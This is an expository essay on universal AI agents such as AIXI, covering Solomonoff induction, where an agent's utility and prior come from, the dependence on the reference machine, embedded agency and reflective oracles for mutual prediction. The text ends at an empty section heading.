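# Where the utility function of a universal agent comes from: AIXI, prediction and evolution

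## Universal agents and the regress problem

A universal agent is an idealised agent that predicts with a prior over all computable hypotheses and chooses its actions by expected utility. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of general intelligence. AIXI combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which dates from 1964, assigns probabilities to what might happen next. Sequential decision theory turns those probabilities into choices, given a ranking of outcomes. Solomonoff's half is very general, but the ranking comes from outside the theory, and attempts to explain its origin tend to rely on something else that needs the same kind of explanation. The prior raises a similar difficulty, and so does any model an agent might have of itself.

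### Prediction with a universal prior

In sequence prediction, a predictor sees the symbols $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ and assigns a probability to each candidate for $x_n$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) lists weather and stock-market forecasting, the number series in IQ tests, and classification among the problems that take this form.

A predictor that knew the process behind the data could compute the right probabilities directly. Usually it does not know, and Solomonoff's solution was to let in every process that a computer can simulate and to give more weight to those with short programs:

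$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x$ is the string of data so far, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. $U$ is also called the reference machine, because program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. The sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, written $U(p)=x*$, where the star stands for any continuation. The length of $p$ in bits is $\ell(p)$. Strictly, the sum includes only minimal programs, which have no bits left over once $U$ has printed $x$.

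The powers of two have a simple reading. Fair coin flips on the program tape of $U$ would produce a given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $\xi(x)$, the universal prior, is the chance that a machine with a random program begins by printing $x$. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The probability of the next symbol then follows from the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities,

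$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{<n})},$$

where $x_{<n}$ stands for the first $n-1$ symbols and $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$. Programs that printed something other than the observed data have dropped out of both sums, and this elimination is all the learning there is.

Another way to write the prior makes the hypotheses visible:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

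Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis, a probability distribution over sequences that some program can approximate from below. It assigns probability $\nu(x)$ to $x$ and has weight $w_\nu$ in the mixture. Its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\nu)$, is the length of the shortest program for it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the prior both as a mixture and as a sum over programs; the two forms agree up to a constant factor.

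The main reason to trust such a prior is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose that a binary sequence is drawn from some computable distribution $\mu$. At each step, $\xi$ and $\mu$ each assign a probability to the next symbol. The expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities, over the whole infinite sequence, is less than $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, this bound is about 347. Because the sum is finite, the differences must go to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Neither $K$ nor $\xi$ is computable, however, so a real machine can only approximate them.

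### AIXI

An agent differs from a predictor in that its outputs affect what it sees next. In AIXI the interaction runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent emits an action $a_k$, say a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept with two parts: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. Rewards may be rare. A chess player could get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

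$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The present cycle is $k$, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The innermost sum, on the right, is the universal prior with actions as an extra input. Here $q$ is a program for an environment, and $U(q,a_1..a_m)$ is the machine's output when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given those actions. Actions and percepts from before cycle $k$ keep their actual values, so environments that are inconsistent with the history contribute nothing. The bracket is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$.

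The remaining symbols do the planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because the agent will have seen the percept of cycle $k$ before it must choose $a_{k+1}$, and its later choices can take account of it. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest expected total reward. (The probabilities lack a normalising factor, which would be the same for every action and so cannot alter the choice.)

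AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may well do better in a single environment. The usual measure of universal intelligence is this same average, so AIXI scores highest on it by definition.

Hutter's "HeavenHell" example shows how little a good average guarantees in any one environment. There are two environments and two possible first actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, action 1 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle for ever, and action 0 brings nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it must make the only choice that matters before it has any evidence. An agent with an unlucky prior can therefore lose all future reward in the first cycle, whereas a predictor with an unlucky prior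 makes some errors and recovers. For AIXI in general, Hutter can show that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one, which is a weaker result than the one for prediction.

### Reward and utility

Reward and utility are easy to confuse because Hutter's 2003 article defines utility as the sum of future rewards. A reward is a number that reaches the agent as part of a percept, much as a pixel value does. A utility function assigns a number to each whole history (the sequence of the agent's actions and percepts) or to each world that the agent might bring about. The sum of rewards is one of many utility functions on histories. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that an optimal policy still exists when any continuous utility function replaces the reward sum. Roughly, a utility function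 is continuous if events in the very distant future can change its value only a little.

A one-step case shows why the difference matters. Two agents have the same beliefs about their environment, giving hypothesis H1 a weight of 0.8 and H2 a weight of 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 if H1 is true and 0 if H2 is true. Action B earns 0.5 either way. One agent's utility is the reward $r$, and the other's is $1-r$.

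| Action and scoring | Value under H1 (0.8) | Value under H2 (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored by $r$ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, scored by $r$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, scored by $1-r$ | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B, scored by $1-r$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent that values $r$ picks A, by 0.8 to 0.5, while the agent that values $1-r$ picks B, by 0.5 to 0.2. Both expect the same percepts from each action and would predict equally well. A utility function that gives 1 to every history beginning with action B and 0 to all others is continuous, and an agent with this utility picks B whatever its prior. Predictions alone therefore do not determine a utility function, however accurate they are.

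AIXI learns from experience which actions lead to reward, and *From AGI to ASI* correctly describes it as uncertain about the reward function as well as about the dynamics of its environment. This learning does not exempt AIXI from the point, because the bracket $[r_k+\dots+r_m]$ specifies the goal of obtaining a high total reward before the first cycle begins, and no percept can revise it.

Hutter calls AIXI a complete theory, in contrast with frameworks such as subjective expected utility that leave some choices to the user. Once the sets of actions and percepts, a reasonable $U$ and a lifetime $m$ are fixed, the formula determines every action. The claim of completeness seems right for the agent's behaviour once it is receiving percepts, but it is less convincing for the agent's goals, because whoever or whatever computes $r_k$ must specify them. Hutter acknowledges in the 2003 article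 that, except in special cases, nobody knows the utility function in advance. He has the environment supply the reward because humans will eventually be that environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

### Agents outside and inside their world

In the AIXI formula, the environment programs receive actions and send back percepts, but nothing they compute can stop or rewrite the agent's own computation. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating him.

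*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) builds on the same comparison. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she predicts and tries to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four differences between them, which they admit are intertwined: Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else around her.

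Because of these differences, much of the mathematics above does not apply to Emmy. A Bayesian predictor starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and discards the ones that fail, but Emmy cannot fit even one complete hypothesis about a world that contains her in her head. It is also less clear what it means for her to choose. Offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, Alexei would compare two inputs to a function. But if Emmy knows herself so well that she is certain to take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and the usual formula for its expected utility divides by zero.

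An embodied agent is an embedded agent with a physical body, which accidents can damage or destroy and which somebody might copy. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and remarks that without a teacher to guide it at first, the robot would run out of battery. The formula does not naturally represent that event, since it assumes that the agent keeps acting until cycle $m$, whatever happens. The closest thing to death in the mathematics is a technical defect of the prior: some of its hypotheses stop producing percepts after a finite time, so the percept probabilities add up to less than one, and no algorithm can sort these hypotheses out beforehand. Several researchers have interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. In any case, an embodied agent must survive to collect any further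 utility, whatever its utility function rewards.

### Three regresses

Universal agents face three foundational regresses, one each for the prior, the self-model and the utility. A regress arises when whatever justifies or supplies one of these depends on something else of the same kind, which in turn depends on another.

The rules of probability turn prior probabilities into posterior ones but, as Hutter notes, they don't determine the priors. He relies on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as the only principle general enough to assign a prior in every situation. Occam's razor then needs a justification too. Pointing to the past success of simple hypotheses means inferring the future from the past, which itself requires a prior. Appealing to a prior over possible priors raises the question of how to justify that prior. The choice of reference machine $U$ also needs a justification,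 because it affects which programs are short. This problem is less pressing for a pure predictor, because Solomonoff's convergence theorem shows that data will eventually correct its weights. The heaven-and-hell case shows that an agent cannot count on having enough time for that correction.

The self-model regress concerns what an agent can represent. AIXI is uncomputable, while all its hypotheses are computable or at least approximable from below, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include AIXI may not help, because the agent that is optimal for the larger class may again be harder to compute than the members of that class, and so be missing from it. A careful choice of class avoids this. Wyeth and Hutter report that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute let the hypotheses include machines that can consult a "reflective"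 oracle, an idealised source of answers about machines that can themselves consult it. The resulting version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments in its class, so the regress stops, though the agent still needs unlimited computation. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents that model the first. To predict another agent, the first must predict what the other expects of it, which depends on what the other thinks the first expects, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes this recursion its central problem and addresses it with agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. This approach depends on a "grain of truth", the condition that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives some weight, because otherwise the predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

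The last question is where the utility comes from. AIXI's reward may come from a teacher, whose judgments express what the teacher wants. Those wants also have a source, perhaps other teachers, an employer or childhood experiences. Moving the reward inside the agent does not obviously help. Hutter suggests that his robot's reward should combine its own "well-being", such as battery level and the condition of its body parts, with praise and blame from teachers. Someone still has to decide that a full battery is worth having and how much it should count relative to the teachers' praise and blame.

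### Where a regress can end

Philosophers have studied this pattern mostly in connection with reasons for belief. In *Infinitism*, Peter Klein presents it as a conversation in which a person gives a reason for a belief, then, when asked, a reason for that reason, and so on. The process can continue without end, return to a reason already given, or stop at a reason for which the person offers no other. These seem to be the only possibilities. Each has defenders and faces a standard objection.

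Infinitists accept a chain of justification that never ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* lists among the usual objections that human minds are finite and that an endless chain does not explain where justification originates. An endless chain need not be a fault, since every whole number has a successor and this causes no problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* treats separately the cases in which the regress itself might be a reason to reject a theory. A chain of teachers looks like one of these cases. If each teacher's standards are good only because the previous teacher's were, going back another generation does not help anyone find out whether any of them were good.

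Circularity may be an acceptable solution to the self-model regress. If two agents' predictions of each other are each correct given the other's, the recursion has reached a consistent state, which is what the problem required. But circularity settles very little about utility. Hutter mentions that the environment could itself interpret part of the agent's output as a reward, so one can imagine two agents that each provide the other's reward. If both always send the maximum, each receives as much utility as it can, and neither has any reason to do one thing in the world rather than another.

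The remaining option is to stop the regress somewhere, which in epistemology is called foundationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines it as the view that some basic beliefs count as justified, or as knowledge, without depending on any other belief for that status, and that every other justified belief ultimately depends on basic ones. Critics usually object that the stopping place is arbitrary. Hutter traces the prior to Occam's razor and the utility to the people who give the rewards, and stops there. A critic can ask for further justification in both cases.

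A stopping point for the regress could be meant to justify or only to explain causally. A justification must end in something that is a good reason in its own right, whereas a causal explanation can end wherever it no longer needs another item of the same kind. Natural selection explains why many animals like sugar, since ancestors that liked it left more descendants. That explanation can be complete without showing that sugar is good for an animal now, or that the animal has any reason to keep seeking it. Hutter's remark that the biological goal of animals and humans is "to survive and spread" could mean that selection produced creatures that act that way, or that such creatures ought to aim at surviving and spreading. The second reading would need a different kind of argument.

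A causal stopping point may be enough for a base-level utility, one that does not derive from a further utility or from an evaluator who has one. Selection has causes in chemistry and physics, but these causes have no utilities. An explanation that traces an animal's preferences back through selection therefore leaves the domain of utilities, whereas one that runs through a chain of teachers never does. Something similar might hold for priors. Hutter considers the possibility that evolution's enormous computation has written information into human genes that guides human reasoning and that nobody could derive efficiently from a simple formula. He raises this as a worry for his own programme, since a short definition of intelligence would then lack the important part. If he is right to worry, a good prior could have a complete causal history but no justification that anyone can state.

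## Solomonoff's prior and the choice of reference machine

Two people who use different reference machines will give different weights to the same hypotheses. The choice of machine matters less for a predictor than for an agent, whose behavior it can determine entirely.

### The invariance theorem

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if an interpreter comes first. Suppose that $U$ needs an interpreter of $c$ bits to run programs written for $V$. Put this interpreter in front of $V$'s shortest program for a string $x$, and $U$ prints $x$ too, so

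$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

The argument also works in the other direction, with an interpreter that may have a different length. The complexities of $x$ on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, a result called the invariance theorem.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows with a simple example that the constant can be enormous. Let $s$ be the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, the string $s$ almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input is 0 and passes everything after an initial 1 to $U_{\text{nice}}$. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal and needs only one extra bit to run any program for $U_{\text{nice}}$, yet it gives $s$ a probability above one half. $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million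 bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because the interpreter has to contain $s$.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the order of the choices matters. If someone fixes two machines before collecting data, the two complexities per symbol converge as the data grow, but if the data come first, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

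The log score of a predictor is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, and its log loss is the same number with the sign reversed. The universal prior is a sum of non-negative terms $w_\nu\nu(x)$, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)\ge w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

This property is dominance. Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the signs gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\nu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

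The left side is the mixture's total log loss on $x$, because the probabilities it assigns to successive symbols multiply to $\xi(x)$ and their logarithms add. With $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, the mixture's loss exceeds hypothesis $\nu$'s by at most $K(\nu)$ bits. The bound holds for every sequence of any length, whether or not $\nu$ is true.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 1,000-bit program on one machine and a 1,100-bit program on another. Its weight on the second machine is smaller by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, but the largest possible excess loss rises only from 1,000 bits to 1,100. A predictor could use up the extra hundred bits by giving probability one half to a hundred events that the hypothesis had predicted with certainty, or probability one tenth to about thirty such events. Over a million symbols, the extra loss is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol, and Solomonoff's bound on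 the total squared error rises by about 35.

These figures apply to the ideal predictor, which nobody can compute. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that learn to approximate the universal mixture. Their guarantee still holds when the reference machine changes, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. For an interpreter of $c$ bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to $4^c$, which is about $10^{60}$ when $c = 100$.

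Hilary Putnam showed, in an argument that Sterkenburg restates, that no computable predictor can have the full guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol. Neth builds on the same difficulty in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Defenders of the theory answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that different priors converge, and the objection that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But different approximations do not always converge, so defenders can't rely on both answers together.

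### Priors that fix an agent's behaviour

Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimates become accurate for the policy it follows, but not necessarily for the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this difference in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to prove that AIXI has no invariance theorem. They construct universal priors that give some weight to every environment, as the theory requires, but make AIXI behave absurdly.

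Their "dogmatic" prior can hold AIXI to almost any behaviour. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as the universal mixture $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, say 0.001. Leike and Hutter scale an agent's prospects to lie between 0, for no reward ever, and 1, for full reward always. An agent that departs from $\pi$ faces a probability of about 0.999 of getting nothing, so its prospects are below 0.001 even if everything else goes perfectly. If it expects more than 0.001 from following $\pi$, it will follow $\pi$.

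Experience cannot change this, because while the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to every percept, so no percept shifts weight from one to the other. AIXI departs from $\pi$ only if the reward it expects from following $\pi$ becomes very low. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half right.

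The same prior does a predictor almost no harm. Since $\xi'$ is never smaller than $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, dominance limits the predictor's extra loss to 11 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. On histories in which the agent follows $\pi$, the extra loss is less than one bit, even though the same change of prior can determine an agent's actions for life.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference" prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the new machine first reads $m$ random bits and uses them to flip or keep each of the agent's actions before passing them on. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same probabilities for percepts, so all policies are equally good, and AIXI's choices depend only on its tie-breaking rule. This machine is less worrying because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and a similar trick works against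 prediction, where the usual error bound gives no guarantee about the first $m$ symbols if every program is that long.

AIXI can do badly even when its mistakes are reversible. For example, it can get stuck on a mediocre slot machine when it could switch at any time. It discounts the future, so it must start collecting reward before it has explored much, and it never corrects its prior's biases about the actions it doesn't try. A Bayesian agent does approach the best possible performance if it can always get back to any earlier situation, fully observes its state and looks ever further ahead. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds deliberate exploration and approaches optimal value on average over time in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. To do this, it takes actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. This standard of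 optimality also judges an agent by the best that it can still do, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap can meet it easily.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones. Suppose a rival were never worse than policy $\pi$ and sometimes better. The two must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one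 action.

AIXI also gets the top score for Legg-Hutter intelligence, the weighted-average measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, but only if the agent and the test use the same machine. If the test is fixed, some choice of machine for AIXI brings its score as close as one likes to the minimum that any policy can get. If AIXI is fixed, the tester can put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives low reward forever after AIXI's first action and high reward after any other. AIXI then scores near 0, and policies that start with a different action score near 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior puts its score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. That seems right to me only in a qualified sense, because the theorems establish that universality alone does not make an agent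 competent but leave open whether some machines are better choices than others.

### The search for a natural machine

The machines behind these priors look contrived. To allow only natural machines, one could require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. By their estimates, the requirement may not even exclude the dogmatic prior. The interpreter in one direction needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 10 in the example above, and the length of the other depends mainly on the complexities of the standard machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. When $\pi$ is "do nothing", both interpreters can be short.

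Müller tried to avoid relying on a standard machine. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs only one bit to emulate $U_{\text{nice}}$, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million to emulate $U_{\text{bad}}$. Once a machine has read a bit, the way it treats the rest of its input defines another machine, so random bits produce a random walk among universal machines. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, they would provide a natural weighting of machines in which $U_{\text{bad}}$ would be rare.

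No such frequencies exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$, in which the chance of passing from $M_i$ to the next is $1-2^{-i}$. A walk that starts at $M_1$ has a probability of at least 0.288 of following the chain for ever and never returning. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. Relabelling the outputs of every machine in a suitable set by any computable one-to-one rule gives another set that is equally well justified. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one can list the positions of the particles before or after their velocities and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either encoding.

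He infers that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail. The argument is convincing for any criterion based only on how machines emulate each other, since relabelling leaves those relations unchanged. It is less convincing for a criterion that uses facts about the world.

More recent proposals have not solved the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over all universal machines and proves that this gives the same class of priors as before, so the extra level does not narrow the choice. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that adopting Solomonoff's prior replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Agreement would make results comparable,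 but it would not be evidence that the machine suits the world. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Many results about prediction meet that standard, but given Leike and Hutter's theorems, very few results about AIXI do.

### Does simplicity justify the prior?

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that a justification for preferring short programs that doesn't require a privileged machine is circular. The justification is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data and a theorem shows that they are reliable, so a preference for simplicity appears to lead to the truth. But these predictors are also Bayesian mixtures over all effective hypotheses, meaning those that a program can approximate from below, and a Bayesian mixture is reliable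 whenever the truth is among its hypotheses. The theorem therefore shows that a predictor that assumes the data have an effective source is reliable when they do.

The dominance inequality supports Sterkenburg's charge. It requires only that $w_\nu$ be positive, not that simple hypotheses get more weight. If we swapped the weights of a 50-bit hypothesis and a 5,000-bit one, the mixture would still converge if either were true, though more slowly for the 50-bit hypothesis and faster for the other. Some discounting is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights must add up to no more than one, so only finitely many can exceed any given positive level. But we can satisfy that condition with the hypotheses in any order. If Sterkenburg is right, Occam's razor can still be a sensible assumption, but Solomonoff's theorem doesn't prove it.

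### The prior that evolution supplied

In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that no justification starts from nothing. He gives the example of drawing three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, the chance is 7/11. Both calculations use the same rules of probability and differ only in the prior. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect whatever has happened often to stop happening, and that defend this prior on the grounds that it has never worked before.

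He keeps examining the prior with the mind he has, since any examination has to use some mind. He asks how well Occam's razor works in practice, and whether the brain's history gives reason to trust it. He argues that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with anti-inductive priors, although it also shaped human brains for the savannah and not for mathematics. He distinguishes this from the circularity of a sheet of paper with a false mass for the helium atom and a statement that everything on the paper is true, because selection connects brains with their surroundings and nothing connects the paper with helium.

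Still, the appeal to selection does not justify induction. Selection favoured expectations that suited our ancestors' conditions, but we would need induction to conclude that the same expectations will suit future conditions. An anti-inductive mind could accept the history of selection and conclude that human brains are due to fail. Yudkowsky concedes that no argument would persuade a listener who did not already reason in some suitable way.

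Evolution explains why people start with the priors they do. It works through births and deaths, not beliefs, so it needed no prior of its own to produce the first brains, and the causal regress can end there. This explanation also avoids Müller's symmetry, because relabelling a brain's outputs would change which animals eat and which starve. A population can survive first mistakes that kill the individuals who make them. The dominance inequality also has a counterpart for competing lineages.

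For someone who already trusts induction a little, this history also tests the human prior. If the causes of our expectations had no connection with what happened to our ancestors, we would have reason, by our own standards, to doubt those expectations. The result is favourable but limited, since selection favours accuracy only where it helps reproduction. For example, an animal that inherits a fear of every unfamiliar berry never tastes one, so it never observes evidence against the fear, much like an agent with a dogmatic prior. If familiar food is plentiful, the fear can last for many generations even when most of the berries are harmless.

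## Universal agents that predict themselves

No hypothesis in AIXI's universal prior describes a world that contains AIXI, whichever reference machine defines the prior. If two AIXI agents met, neither would therefore have a correct theory of the other. Since 2015, researchers have constructed universal agents that belong to their own hypothesis class, and the most recent ones predict their own actions along with everything else.

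### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

A program that approximates a hypothesis from below produces a series of estimates that may rise but never fall. A program can approximate the mixture in the same way, so the mixture is a member of the class. AIXI is not a member, because it has to compare actions. If the estimates so far put action A ahead of action B, the estimate for B may still rise above A's. The probability that AIXI chooses A then drops from 1 to 0, which an approximation from below does not allow.

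Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program's guesses converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close they are. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is limit computable, but it is still outside the class of environments that AIXI considers. Solomonoff's convergence theorem therefore does not guarantee that AIXI's predictions will converge when the environment contains another AIXI.

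Adding the missing agent by hand does not work. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list, so agent 2 adds it. This changes agent 2's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may be missing from agent 1's list. Agent 1 adds that policy, its own best policy changes, and agent 2's list is out of date again. The process ends only if the lists reach a fixed point, where they already contain the best policies of agents whose beliefs are based on those lists.

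The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer stated the requirement in 1993. An agent's beliefs $\xi$ contain a grain of truth if there is a constant $c>0$ such that

$$\xi(h)\ge c\,\mu(h)$$

for every history $h$, where $\mu$ gives the true probabilities. This is the dominance property from Solomonoff's theory, applied to a world that includes other agents. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies of agents whose beliefs spread over that same class.

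Small solutions are easy to find. One, for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of all policies that cooperate until some round $t$, defect from then on, and answer any earlier defection by defecting forever. An agent that expects its opponent to defect first at round $t$ does best to defect one round earlier, and that policy is also in the class. But this class is tiny, and the agents must know the game. The class of all policies is too large, because it is uncountable and no useful prior can cover it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it took 22 years to find a rich class that works.

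### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved this problem in *Reflective Oracles*. They start from the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can predict this and show tails, but the first can predict that too and switch to tails. No pair of deterministic choices is stable. If each program runs the other to find out what it will show, both run forever.

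Computer scientists often study such problems by giving programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. The usual halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, does not help here because it cannot in general answer questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Each question is whether a program $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, where $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is greater than $p$ and 0 if it is less. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent.

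Because the oracle may answer randomly when a probability equals the threshold, a machine can do the opposite of what the oracle predicts without creating a paradox. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make $1-q=0$. If $1-q$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make $1-q=1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $1-q=\tfrac12$. At that value the oracle may answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $M$ then outputs 1 half of the time, as required.

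The value one half comes only from $M$'s query. If $M$ queried the oracle about 0.7 instead, the same steps would give $1-q=0.7$, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3.

A single oracle has to satisfy these conditions for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the probability of the answer 1 for every query and the probability of the output 1 for every program. In a permitted revision of the table, each program's entry follows from the program's next step of computation, and each query's entry becomes 1, 0 or, at the threshold, any number between them. A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, provided that the permitted revisions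 never have gaps between them. If the oracle had to answer with certainty at the threshold, there would be a gap, and the program that contradicts the oracle would have no consistent entry.

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. Suppose that action 0 leads to an outcome with utility 1 and action 1 to an outcome with utility 0.75. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

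$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

and asks whether this probability exceeds one half. The answer is 0, and the agent takes action 0. The method still works when the outcomes depend on other agents that are consulting the same oracle about this one, because the agent never has to simulate them.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Conversely, they prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Reflective oracles are therefore not unique. For example, when two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, and each equilibrium has its own oracle. If one driver consulted the "left" oracle and the other the "right" one, they would crash. The regress of mutual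 prediction ends only because the agents share an oracle that already fixes one of the consistent answers.

### How computable the solution is

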